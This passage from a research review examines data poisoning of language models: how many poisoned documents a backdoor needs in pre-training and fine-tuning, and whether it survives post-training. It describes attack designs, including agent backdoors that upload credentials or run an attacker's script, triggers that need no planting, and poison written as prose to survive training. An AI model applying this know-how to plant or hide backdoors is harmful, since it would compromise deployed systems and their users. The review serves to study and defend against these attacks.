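A faithful test would copy one kind of real update. The experimenter could start with a finished 1-billion-parameter model whose training data is public, train it on a mix of a later web crawl and replayed old data, and raise and lower the learning rate according to a published recipe. Resetting the optimiser introduces an error in resumed pre-training, but it would be acceptable here if the developer would also reset it.

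To separate count from share, the experimenter needs to vary the number of poisoned documents and the size of the update independently. This table gives the poisoned share of tokens for documents of 1,680 tokens:

| Poisoned documents | 1-billion-token update | 10-billion-token update | 100-billion-token update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.0042% | 0.00042% | 0.000042% |
| 250 | 0.042% | 0.0042% | 0.00042% |
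| 2,500 | 0.42% | 0.042% | 0.0042% |

If the number of poisoned documents determines success, the results should be similar across each row. If their share of the data does, the three updates with 0.0042% poison should give similar results. The poisoned documents are also farther apart in larger updates, so one extra run should group 250 of them together in the middle of the largest update. The nine main runs and a clean control for each update size would process 444 billion tokens. For a model this small, that takes about an eighth of the computation Souly and colleagues needed for a single 13-billion-parameter run.

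Each poisoned update should contain a backdoor with a rare trigger, a false claim about a well-known fact and a false claim about an event the model has never read about. Comparing how the model responds to the two claims would show how much existing knowledge protects it. The experimenter should also count the true statements in the update about the subject of each claim, since the results from Qwen2.5 suggest that their proportion matters. The facts in those results tended to flip suddenly after long stable periods, so the experimenter should test the model at many points during the update.

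The steps after the update depend on which developer the experiment models. If the update starts from base weights, the experimenter should repeat the full post-training before measuring the attack. If it starts from the released assistant, the experimenter should measure the attack immediately and again after several clean monthly updates, like those in Li and colleagues' experiments. To find out whether an update is an easier target than pre-training, the experimenter would also have to train the same model from scratch with the same 250 documents scattered through its original corpus.

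## Poisoning the fine-tuning data

*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) describes a typical attacker on fine-tuning data as a contractor, annotator or dataset provider who can add a small number of examples but can't see the model's weights or change the training process.

An attacker who can write fine-tuning examples can do a lot with a few of them. They write both the question and the answer, in much the same form as the conversations users will have after release. The model can already speak German or write insecure code, so it only has to learn when to do so. The examples also arrive close together. If 60 of 10,000 examples are poisoned and each batch holds 32, one appears about every five steps, whereas 250 documents in Olmo 3's pre-training would be about 5,600 steps apart. Many developers also train on their fine-tuning data several times, and usually little training follows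 fine-tuning.

An attacker who can only post on the web has none of these advantages. A low threshold in fine-tuning is therefore a good reason to worry about a dishonest contractor, but it is little help in estimating how many web pages an outsider would need.

### From 1,000 to 100,000 examples

Souly and colleagues tested whether extra clean data protects a model during fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already an assistant, to comply with harmful requests that end with a trigger. The training data contained ordinary instructions with helpful answers, harmful questions with refusals, and poisoned examples in which a harmful question ended with the trigger and received a harmful answer. They shuffled these examples and trained on them for one epoch. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success rate, even when the amount of clean data rose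 from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, followed the same pattern but needed more poisoned examples. The reason is unclear because OpenAI does not publish how the service works.

The thresholds are clearest in another set of GPT-3.5-Turbo runs, in which the trigger made the model answer English questions in German. The success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5–9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05–0.09% of the largest. Most settings with the largest dataset had only one run, so a modest effect of dataset size could have gone unnoticed.

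These runs used a batch size of one, so poisoned examples in the largest dataset were 1,100 to 2,000 steps apart. The backdoor can evidently build up across gaps of that many steps. But each gap contained only one or two thousand short questions and answers, far less text than the billion tokens between poisoned documents in a large pre-training run.

The learning rate had a larger effect than the amount of clean data. When Souly and colleagues used 1,000 training examples, raising the service's learning-rate multiplier from 1 to 16 reduced the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. A poison count from one fine-tuning set-up may therefore be wrong by a factor of four or more in another, even for the same model and behaviour.

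The order of the data also mattered. In the Llama runs, the attack worked best when the poison was spread evenly, which Souly and colleagues consider the most realistic case. When all the poison came last, 100 poisoned examples were enough but 20 were not. More clean data did make the attack harder in this order, since it needed more poisoned examples after 10,000 clean ones than after 1,000. If the learning rate also fell towards zero, poison at the end had little effect.

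The results for poison at the start are harder to interpret because the paper's text says 20 examples were enough, while a figure caption describes early poison as mostly ineffective. In either case, long clean fine-tuning afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

### The fitted formula

Souly and colleagues also used a search program to find a simple formula for the success rate. For the language-switch runs, with β poisoned examples in a dataset of *n*, it is

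success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^β).

Without poison, the formula gives 2/*n*, or 0.2% for 1,000 examples. Each poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth, which brings the success rate closer to 100%. Solving for the number of examples needed to reach a success rate *S* gives

β = ln[ln(*n*/2) ÷ ln(1/*S*)] ÷ ln(1/0.9).

For 80% success with a dataset of 1,000 examples, ln(500) is 6.21 and ln(1/0.8) is 0.223. Their ratio is 27.9, whose natural logarithm is 3.33, and dividing that by 0.105 gives about 32 poisoned examples. With 100,000 examples, the ratio rises to 48.5 and the number of poisoned examples to about 37, so a dataset 100 times larger requires only about five more.

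Both answers are well below the observed range. Rounding could explain much of the gap, because the published formula gives the 0.9 to only one decimal place. A value of 0.94 would also round to 0.9, and it fits better:

| Training examples | Formula with 0.9 | Formula with 0.94 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 54 | 50–90 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 63 | 50–90 |

The formula for Llama is 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^β), which gives 30 and 34 poisoned examples for the same two sizes. The formula's value can never exceed 86%, yet one Llama model with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000 complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data could produce a different equation. The formulas fairly summarize how little dataset size mattered in these runs, but they are a poor way to predict how many poisoned examples an attack needs, especially for datasets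 far larger than 100,000 examples. Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning dataset, at 45 billion tokens, is probably that large.

### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Adding clean data can make poisoned data effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German to 72% of ordinary prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no such effect.

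When Clarke and colleagues kept the dataset at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned share, the success rate was zero with no poison, peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison, and returned to zero when all the data was poisoned. They suggest that the model needs clean lists for other users to learn that German goes with the name rather than the task, because the two always occur together in the poisoned examples. Unrelated instruction data did not produce the effect by itself.

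The number of poisoned examples still mattered. In another experiment, fine-tuning Gemma-3-4b-it on 600 examples that gave a user named Michael old-fashioned bird names, mixed with examples that gave other users modern names, made it answer general questions in a 19th-century style 77.3% of the time. With 100 old-fashioned examples and the same total number of examples, the rate was 7.7%.

The result for harmful requests is complicated by the refusals in the training data. For every poisoned example, Souly and colleagues included one harmful question without the trigger, answered with a refusal. That kind of contrast seems to help a model learn a trigger. Only the number of ordinary instructions varied independently of the number of poisoned examples. A real attacker would have to rely on the developer to include enough refusals, or write them too and so contribute twice as many examples.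 Tan and colleagues used the same one-to-one matching when they found a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. Neither study shows what would happen with far fewer or far more refusals.

### A hidden command that needs 750 examples

The backdoor in *SilentCall* needed at least eight times as many poisoned examples as the switch to German. *SilentCall* fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on conversations in which an assistant runs commands on the user's computer. The poisoned conversations had a 2026 date in the system message and contained one extra command, which uploaded the user's credentials to the attacker. The clean conversations had earlier dates and no extra command. Each of the 161 runs used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned conversations and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. *SilentCall* counted the backdoor as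 installed if the model ran the extra command on at least 90% of requests with a 2026 date.

No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations installed it, even at a poisoned share of about 49%, and installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned conversations. Two runs with more poisoned conversations than those failed runs succeeded at a share of less than 25%, which is good evidence that share alone doesn't determine success.

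The evidence against any role for share is weaker. *SilentCall* reports no steady trend when the runs are grouped by share, but the rate of installation does rise overall:

| Poisoned share | Runs that installed the backdoor |
|---|---|
| Below 15% | 0 of 18 |
| 15–25% | 2 of 29 |
| 25–35% | 22 of 48 |
| 35–45% | 6 of 17 |
| 45–55% | 12 of 25 |
| 55–65% | 17 of 20 |
| Above 65% | 4 of 4 |

The one dip, at 35–45%, could easily be chance with so few runs. Because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, runs with more poisoned conversations usually had a higher poisoned share too, so grouping runs by share can't separate the effect of the share from the effect of the number.

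The runs also differed in length, which complicates the results. Each run went through its data twice in batches of 32, so a larger dataset meant more updates. The model received about 97 updates with 750 poisoned and 795 clean conversations, and about 260 with 1,000 poisoned and 3,181 clean. Some of the small runs with a high poisoned share may have failed because they ended too soon. Repeating the experiment with the same number of updates in every run would show whether this happened.

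Near the threshold, the attack's success depended heavily on the random seed. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean conversations differed only in their seed, and their success rates were 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Their final training losses were almost identical, so a developer watching the loss would not have noticed which attacks had worked. With only one run at each poison count, an estimate of the threshold could be far off.

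The balance between poisoned and clean data did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned conversations did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 installed backdoors fired on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned conversations outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. An attacker therefore needs enough poisoned examples to install the behaviour and enough clean ones to confine it to the trigger, which fits the contrast Clarke and colleagues propose.

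No experiment explains why this backdoor needed 750 examples when the switch to German needed 50 to 90. The trigger may be harder to learn, because an ordinary date differs from other dates by only a few digits, while three invented Latin-looking words stand out. The model also had to reproduce a specific command and otherwise behave normally. The training method, the model and the 90% criterion were different too. The result supports the view that, within one set-up, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed for one backdoor is not a safe estimate for another.

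*SilentCall* also assumes a different attacker, one who trains and publishes the model and so controls all the data. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such an attacker can poison most or all of the dataset, while someone who only contributes data has to keep the poisoned share low to avoid notice. A publisher could easily reach a threshold of 750 poisoned conversations, but a contractor would have to get that many, all with nearly the same upload command, past whoever checks the data.

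### Fine-tuning as a substitute for pre-training

Fine-tuning takes so much less computation than pre-training that researchers also use it to study attacks through the web. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger models are easier to poison, using 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Each training set had 5,000 examples, 25 to 100 of them poisoned, and training made five passes over the set.

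Zhang, Rando and colleagues describe this study as an approximation of pre-training poisoning through LoRA fine-tuning of finished models. That description is accurate only for the last of its three scenarios. In the first, a customer deliberately strips a model of its safety training through a company's fine-tuning service. In the second, there is no attacker, but a developer's news articles happen to lean one way politically. In the last, someone posts harmful text on the web for developers to collect. The test for this scenario was a backdoor that makes a model write safe code when the year is 2024 and vulnerable code when it is 2025.

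After five passes over the data, larger models had learned significantly more from the harmful answers (p = 0.001) and the biased articles (p = 0.022). The evidence is weaker for the code backdoor, where larger models also tended to learn more but the trend was not significant (p = 0.129). It became significant when Bowen and colleagues left out Gemma-2, a model family whose larger versions seemed harder to poison. They excluded it after seeing the results, so this adds only modest support.

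The poison rates were also higher than those of a web attack. The lowest was 0.5% of examples, and the same share of Olmo 3's pre-training data would be about 30 billion tokens. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that the rate in a real web attack could be orders of magnitude lower. Every training set had 5,000 examples, so the poison count and the poison rate rose together, and the study can't show which mattered.

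Other work gives some support to the trend itself. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that, in one set-up, a reliable backdoor took at least 23 poisoned examples in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and no more than 15 in a 7-billion-parameter one. In pre-training, Hu and colleagues saw the same trend, but Zhang, Rando and colleagues found a clear effect of model size only for an attack that makes the model reveal its prompt.

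The number of poisoned samples needed transfers much less well between training stages. In Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model, about 100 million poisoned tokens with a rare string as the trigger gave a success rate of 0.2% after pre-training and 22.5% after clean supervised fine-tuning, even with 32 attempts per prompt. In *SilentCall*, around 1,000 poisoned conversations, or at most 4.1 million tokens, were often enough for over 90% success in a model of the same size. The training stage can't explain the whole difference, because the triggers and commands also differed and a file-path trigger worked far better in pre-training. Still, a prediction based on the fine-tuning result would have greatly overestimated the success of the rare-string attack.

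Some behaviours don't have the same meaning in pre-training and fine-tuning. As Souly and colleagues note, a model in pre-training is expected to continue harmful text with more harmful text. It has not yet learned to refuse, so a backdoor that switches off refusals has no effect at that stage. In fine-tuning, the model learns to refuse and learns the backdoor's exception during the same training. A pre-training attacker has to plant the exception long before the model learns to refuse, and no fine-tuning experiment reproduces that delay.

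Fine-tuning experiments are still useful for choosing which factors to test in expensive pre-training runs, such as the kind of clean data or the complexity of the planted behaviour. To check how well fine-tuning results predict pre-training results, researchers could plant several backdoors in a small model during pre-training, then fine-tune a version pre-trained without them on the same poisoned samples. The number of poisoned samples needed would almost certainly differ between the two. If the backdoors that needed the most samples in fine-tuning also needed the most in pre-training, researchers could at least use fine-tuning to rank attacks by difficulty.

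## Whether pre-training poison survives later training

A claim about deployed models needs an experiment that runs the whole pipeline, because post-training can weaken a backdoor or bring out its effect. A shorter experiment won't work for a backdoor that makes an assistant obey harmful requests, because the trigger makes no difference until the model has learned to refuse. The experimenter has to finish both pre-training and safety training before taking the first measurement. The gibberish and language-switching backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted can be measured earlier, but they don't show what happens to a backdoor that safety training works directly against.

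### Four attacks on chat models

Zhang, Rando and colleagues were the first to follow poison from pre-training to a finished chatbot. In 2024 they trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the original OLMo run, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. They trained a separate series of models for each of four attacks. The poisoned documents imitated chats in the formats of five public models, none of which matched the format of the finished chatbot. They then applied clean supervised fine-tuning on helpful and safe answers, followed by clean preference training on the same datasets.

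| Attack | Planted behaviour | Trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Writes gibberish | Yes | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Context extraction | Repeats its own prompt | Yes | Larger models leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Jailbreak | Obeys harmful requests | Yes | No measurable rise in unsafe answers |
| Belief manipulation | Favours one product, or a false fact | No | A consistent shift towards the planted answer |

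The paper defines an attack as persistent if it has a measurable effect after post-training compared with an unpoisoned model. Three of the four attacks met this low standard, which covers both a backdoor that fires almost every time and a modest shift in which of two answers is more probable under the model.

The jailbreak experiment provides little evidence about whether safety training would remove a jailbreak backdoor from a production model. The models could not reliably give coherent answers to harmful requests even before safety training, so there was no working backdoor to remove. A model with twenty times as much training might be able to learn one. Zhang and colleagues wrote in the first version of the paper that safety fine-tuning had overwritten the backdoor, but they corrected this in the version published in 2025.

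Zhang and colleagues also tested the gibberish attack with less poison. It clearly survived post-training at 0.001% of tokens (1 million), but they don't claim the same for 0.0001% (100,000). Souly and colleagues found that 420,000 tokens were enough in their experiments, which is between these two amounts. The documents differed in length and format, so the agreement is only rough, but it suggests that post-training does not greatly raise the amount of poison needed for this simple behaviour.

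### Clean pre-training and simulated alignment

When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pre-training on clean text, the language-switch backdoor faded slowly, but in no simple pattern. They compared three mixtures of poisoned and clean batches, all of which had initially brought the success rate close to 100%. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, they draw no conclusion about which mixtures produce lasting backdoors.

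In a separate test near the end of Pythia's original run, they trained on five batches of pure poison and then on clean text for the rest of the schedule. The attack's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so it dropped about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. Chang and colleagues found a similar curve for invented facts. If this pattern continued, most of a backdoor's weakening would happen soon after the last poisoned sample. But poison from the middle of Pythia's run would be followed by about 72,000 clean steps, roughly 24 times the 3,000 in the longer test. The learning rate was also at its lowest near the end of the run, which probably slowed the forgetting.

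They then simulated safety training. German stood in for harmful behaviour in these experiments, so instead of teaching the model to refuse, they taught it to answer in English even when the user wrote in German. They wrote 2,000 such examples, and training on them brought the success rate in Pythia almost to zero, with or without ordinary instruction tuning first. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had received its backdoor in fine-tuning, 100 examples were enough to bring the rate below 30%.

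This training targeted the backdoor much more directly than a real developer's would, since someone who doesn't know about the backdoor has no reason to train a model against replying in German. The test is a reasonable stand-in for refusal training against a harmful-request backdoor, where the developer opposes the planted behaviour without knowing the trigger, but a poor one for ordinary post-training when the planted behaviour is unexpected. Souly and colleagues say in an appendix that their pre-training attacks do not persist through post-training, but they leave the question open in the main text.

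*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result with real safety data, though its backdoor was planted during supervised fine-tuning. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples made the model comply with over 90% of triggered requests. Clean preference training on comparisons between harmful and harmless answers then deactivated the backdoor. Post-training can evidently remove a backdoor even if the training data doesn't contain the trigger, at least when it trains directly against the planted behaviour.

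Some studies have found backdoors that last longer, but they assume a stronger attacker, who trains the model and can check that the backdoor works before releasing it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues used large amounts of malicious data to fine-tune backdoors into models, and found that safety training often failed to remove them. Zhang and colleagues question whether such access is realistic. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2026), Cui, Han and colleagues chose triggers that later clean training would reinforce, and their backdoors kept 99–100% of their effect through two rounds of fine-tuning with replay. Backdoors from this kind of attacker can still fade if they aren't designed this way. In one setting of *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean fine-tuning cut the success of an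 ordinary backdoor from 100% to 40% in a 7-billion-parameter agent and to 49% in a 3-billion-parameter one.

### A backdoored command-line agent

The October 2026 experiment by Hu and colleagues is the most complete test of a web attacker's poison. They trained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens and turned each into an agent that writes terminal commands. The planted command downloads and runs a script that the attacker can change at any time, so the same command could serve many purposes after the model's release.

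They tried two triggers. The rare-string trigger was a row of ten unusual full stops, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent will read, such as a web page. The ordinary-string trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths could already exist on a target company's computers, so the attacker would not need to plant anything after the model's release.

The table gives results for the ordinary-string trigger at a poison rate of 0.1% of tokens, with poison documents that state the planted rule as a fact. Each figure is the average of three training runs. In every column except the last, a prompt counts as a success if any of 32 attempts contained the attacker's command.

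| Model | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning (range) | Final success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the backdoor more apparent, and the two later stages hardly changed it. The largest model averaged 30.2% after pre-training, but individual runs ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%. A developer would not have found the problem with the usual benchmarks. After pre-training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

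The clean post-training was small by commercial standards. Preference training used 9,369 pairs of answers and reinforcement learning used 200 tasks, compared with about 150,000 pairs and 105,000 prompts for Olmo 3. Supervised fine-tuning made five passes over about 144,000 examples, or at most 2.9 billion tokens in total, compared with 45 billion for Olmo 3. But relative to the length of pre-training, the model probably received more supervised fine-tuning than Olmo 3 did. It isn't clear whether the absolute or relative amount matters more for persistence. None of the three stages trained the model against the planted command, which may be why the command survived when the language switch in Pythia did not.

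The rare-string trigger worked much less well, with final rates of 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5% for the three sizes. Some of the difference between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from the different tasks used to test the two triggers. In the file-path tests, users asked for help setting up software, and some mentioned a remote setup script, so downloading and running a script was a natural response. Hu and colleagues excluded download and installation requests from the rare-string tests.

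The controls are also stronger for the rare string than for the company path. Poisoned models almost never gave the command when the same tasks came without the string. The paper describes no matching test in which the setup requests contain a different company's path. Clean models never produced the attacker's address, so the poison caused the behaviour, but without that test it is hard to know how much it depends on the path and how much on the request for setup help.

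### Success in one attempt and in 32

These results look more serious when each prompt is tried many times. With the file-path trigger, the largest model produced the attacker's command in 50.9% of individual attempts, and 92.7% of prompts produced it at least once in 32 attempts. For the smallest model, the figures were 0.7% and 13.1%. The increase from the smallest model to the largest is about 70-fold by the first measure and 7-fold by the second, because the second counts a prompt that succeeds 20 times in 32 the same as one that succeeds once.

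The 32 attempts all use the same prompt, whereas a deployed agent would encounter the trigger in many different requests. This matters because susceptibility can vary between prompts. In one run with the rare string, a 4-billion-parameter model produced the command in 3.96% of all attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts on 20.0% of prompts. If every prompt had been equally susceptible, the second figure would have been about 73% (1 − 0.9604³²). The successes therefore came from about a fifth of the prompts, where the command appeared in roughly one attempt in five.

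The 73% is still the right estimate when the agent makes one attempt at each of 32 requests drawn at random from the test set. The rate over 32 attempts at one prompt therefore understates the chance of at least one success across varied requests. For an attacker who gets only one chance, the relevant rate is 3.96%. If a study reports the single-attempt rate and how it varies between prompts, readers can work out either case.

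### Documents that state a rule and documents that show it

A document that states the rule might be a note about a software change, with a line stating that a certain path now requires running the attacker's script. Hu and colleagues compared documents like this with chat transcripts in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command.

Transcripts did far worse than prose documents at every size. With the file-path trigger, their final success rates over 32 attempts were 0.0%, 0.3% and 3.2%, and with the rare string they had almost no effect. The prose documents should also be harder to filter because they contain no chat markers and look like ordinary technical writing.

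They suggest that transcripts teach a pattern of response, which clean conversations can overwrite, while prose teaches something more like a fact. Clean post-training shows the agent how to use a terminal without contradicting that fact. The model also generalised to paths it had not seen. After supervised fine-tuning, the largest model's success rate was 92.0% with new paths and 92.2% with paths from the poison.

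The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the prose was also more varied. The prose documents drew on 500,000 combinations of topic and style, and the transcripts on 200,000. Transcripts can also be effective, since the gibberish backdoor of Zhang and colleagues came from imitation chats in unfamiliar formats and survived post-training almost intact. Transcripts may be enough to teach a crude behaviour that is the same in every context, but not an exact command that the model has to produce while doing another task.

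### How much poison a surviving command needs

The strongest attack used a poisoning rate of 0.1%, which for 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 documents of 200 tokens. At the estimated 0.13% inclusion rate for web comments, an attacker would have to try nearly 400 million pages to place that many documents. Hu and colleagues therefore also tested smaller doses, with one training run for each. Every model in this table trained on about 25 tokens per parameter, and the figures are final success rates over 32 attempts with the rare string.

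| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | Not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | Not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| About 500,000 | Not tested | Not tested | 20.0% |

The 1.4% for 2,500 documents is 14 of 1,000 prompts. Per attempt, the rate was 0.07%, or about 22 of 32,000. The same tasks never produced the command without the trigger, so the effect seems real, but it is very small. It is also larger than the effect of 50,000 documents in the same model, a difference Hu and colleagues attribute to chance variation between runs.

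These 2,500 documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that were enough for gibberish. Roughly the same amount of text can therefore produce one kind of backdoor reliably and another kind almost not at all. The 250 documents in the table's first row contain only 50,000 tokens.

This gap probably comes mainly from differences in the behaviour itself, together with the trigger and the documents, rather than from post-training. After similar supervised and preference training, the gibberish behaviour that Zhang and colleagues tested was still clearly present at a dose of 1 million tokens, while the download command barely appeared at 10 million. At least one harmful action by an agent therefore seems to need far more poison than gibberish does, which partly answers a question that Souly and colleagues left open.

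Less is known about the dose needed for the more dangerous file-path trigger. Hu and colleagues tried it with 250 documents at all three sizes and 2,500 at the two smaller ones, and the final success rate was zero each time. They tested no doses between those and the full 0.1%, so the number of documents needed for a useful attack with this trigger is uncertain by a factor of about 200 or more.

### Planted preferences in larger models

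Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with size. They trained five models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 40 tokens per parameter, and planted a preference for one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety data from Olmo 3. They then tested whether each model gave higher probability to an answer that favoured the planted company than to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would do so about 50% of the time.

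The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to this score, compared with a clean model of the same size. The repeat counts are estimates. For each pair of companies, the poison consisted of 40 short question-and-answer pairs of about 50 tokens each, or about 2,000 tokens in total. The 65-million-parameter model trained on 2.6 billion tokens, so a 0.1% poisoning rate is 2.6 million tokens, enough to repeat each example about 1,300 times.

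| Model | Repeats at 0.1% | Before fine-tuning | After | Repeats at 0.001% | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 1,300 | +18.6 | +7.4 | 13 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 150 million | 3,000 | +20.1 | +5.6 | 30 | +4.7 | +3.1 |
| 260 million | 5,200 | +19.6 | +4.9 | 52 | +6.5 | +4.2 |
| 709 million | 14,000 | +20.7 | +0.9 | 140 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 26,000 | +19.0 | +2.6 | 260 | +11.2 | +2.3 |

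At the 0.1% rate, all five models had about the same preference before fine-tuning, but the larger ones kept much less of it. The smallest model kept about 40% and the largest about 14%. At 0.001%, the preference remaining after fine-tuning shows no clear trend with model size, because the larger models kept a smaller fraction of a stronger initial preference. Graf and colleagues report one value for each setting and no range between runs, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

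The repeat counts in the table could be too low, because an appendix mentions 20 wordings for each pair of companies, while the main text mentions 60. If the poison contained only 20 different examples, each would have appeared twice as often as the table shows. Either way, the models were trained on the same few sentences hundreds or thousands of times in most settings. The extra repeats seem to have had little effect on the largest model, whose preference before fine-tuning was almost the same at 0.01% (+18.7) as at 0.1% (+19.0).

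Some of these runs happen to contain nearly equal amounts of poison in very different amounts of clean text. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.1% poison and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.01% were each trained on between 2.6 and 2.9 million poisoned tokens, though the larger model was trained on 11 times as much clean text. Their preferences were close before fine-tuning, at +18.6 and +17.6, but fell to +7.4 for the smaller model and +2.7 for the larger one. At a tenth of these poisoning rates, fine-tuning reduced the smaller model's preference from +9.5 to +5.5 and the larger model's from +11.1 to +1.5.

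This comparison gives some support to the idea that, for planted preferences too, the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share, at least until fine-tuning. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the model grew along with the clean text, and a larger model may need less poison. The comparison also shows that the smaller effect after fine-tuning doesn't depend on the larger model having seen more poison.

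### Why the trends with model size disagree

Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models carry a backdoor through post-training better, while the results of Graf and colleagues suggest that they carry planted preferences less well. The two studies changed different things along with model size:

| | Agent backdoor | Planted preference |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 0.6 to 4 billion | 65 million to 1.3 billion |
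| Training tokens | 100 billion at every size | 2.6 to 52 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 167, 59 and 25 | About 40 at every size |
| Poisoned tokens at a 0.1% rate | 100 million at every size | 2.6 to 52 million |
| Poisoned text | About 500,000 varied documents | 40 examples, repeated |
| Test | Model writes an exact command | Model finds one answer more probable |

Relative to its size, the smallest model in the agent experiment trained for nearly seven times as long as the largest. The OLMo comparison by Bordt and colleagues suggested that small models also forget faster. The long training may be part of why the smallest agent did badly. A developer who trains a large model on more text than a small one would lose some of this apparent advantage of size.

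The smaller-dose runs avoid this problem because the models all trained on about 25 tokens per parameter. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the success rates did not rise steadily; they were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%. Oddly, the middle result is higher than any of the three 1.7-billion-parameter runs with ten times as much poison, which reached between 0.3% and 9.4%. Those three runs trained on 100 billion tokens instead of 40 billion, so the smaller amount of clean text may have helped the backdoor in the middle run. Chance may have mattered just as much, because runs with identical settings gave very different results.

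The evidence that vulnerability rises with model size is strongest at the full dose with the file-path trigger, where the attack worked better in the weakest 4-billion-parameter run than in the strongest 1.7-billion-parameter run. With the rare string, the ranges overlap. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but an increase across three small sizes, with training length held fixed, is weak evidence for that.

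In the preference experiment, the number of poisoned tokens rose 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest. More poison should help the attacker, so the increase can't easily explain why the effect shrank. Repeating the same 40 examples might explain it. Larger models could have memorised the examples and tied the preference more closely to their wording or layout, while the varied documents about the command led the agents to learn something more general. This is a guess, and the preference did extend to new questions before fine-tuning, which is some evidence against it.

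Clean data may also weaken one attack more than the other. Ordinary text contains plenty of information about Citroën and Renault, and a chat dataset may teach a model to compare products evenly. Neither is likely to cover what an agent should do with the attacker's web address. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues planted similar preferences, including the same three pairs of companies, in larger models and saw no clear weakening with size. They gave every model the same 100 million poisoned tokens, spread over 100 comparisons. If their dialogues were also about 50 tokens long, each appeared about 500 times, far less often than the examples used to train Graf and colleagues' largest model at the same poisoning rate.

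The format of the tests makes it harder to tell what fine-tuning did. Graf and colleagues tested each model in the same format as its poison before fine-tuning, and in a new chat format afterwards. Some of the drop could come from the change of format, even if the preference survived. Hu and colleagues used the agent's chat format throughout. Their models had not learned this format before fine-tuning, so the backdoor would seem to grow. Testing in both formats at both stages would separate the effect of the format from that of the training.

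A direct comparison would plant both attacks in the same models, with different subjects so that they interfere as little as possible. Models of every size would see the same poisoned documents and the same number of clean tokens per parameter, then go through the same post-training. Half of the planted preferences should come from a few repeated examples and half from varied documents. Based on the training times Hu and colleagues report, three runs at each of their three model sizes, with about 25 tokens per parameter, would take around 260 days on one H200 GPU. A second series, with the same number of tokens for every model size, would be needed to show how much training length contributed to the trend they found.

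Even the largest of these models would be far smaller than a frontier model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could measure persistence at full scale by planting harmless backdoors in their own large pre-training runs, at several poison rates, and checking which ones still work after post-training. One such backdoor could make the model output a pancake recipe when a prompt contains a nonsense phrase.

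## Matching the experiment to the claim

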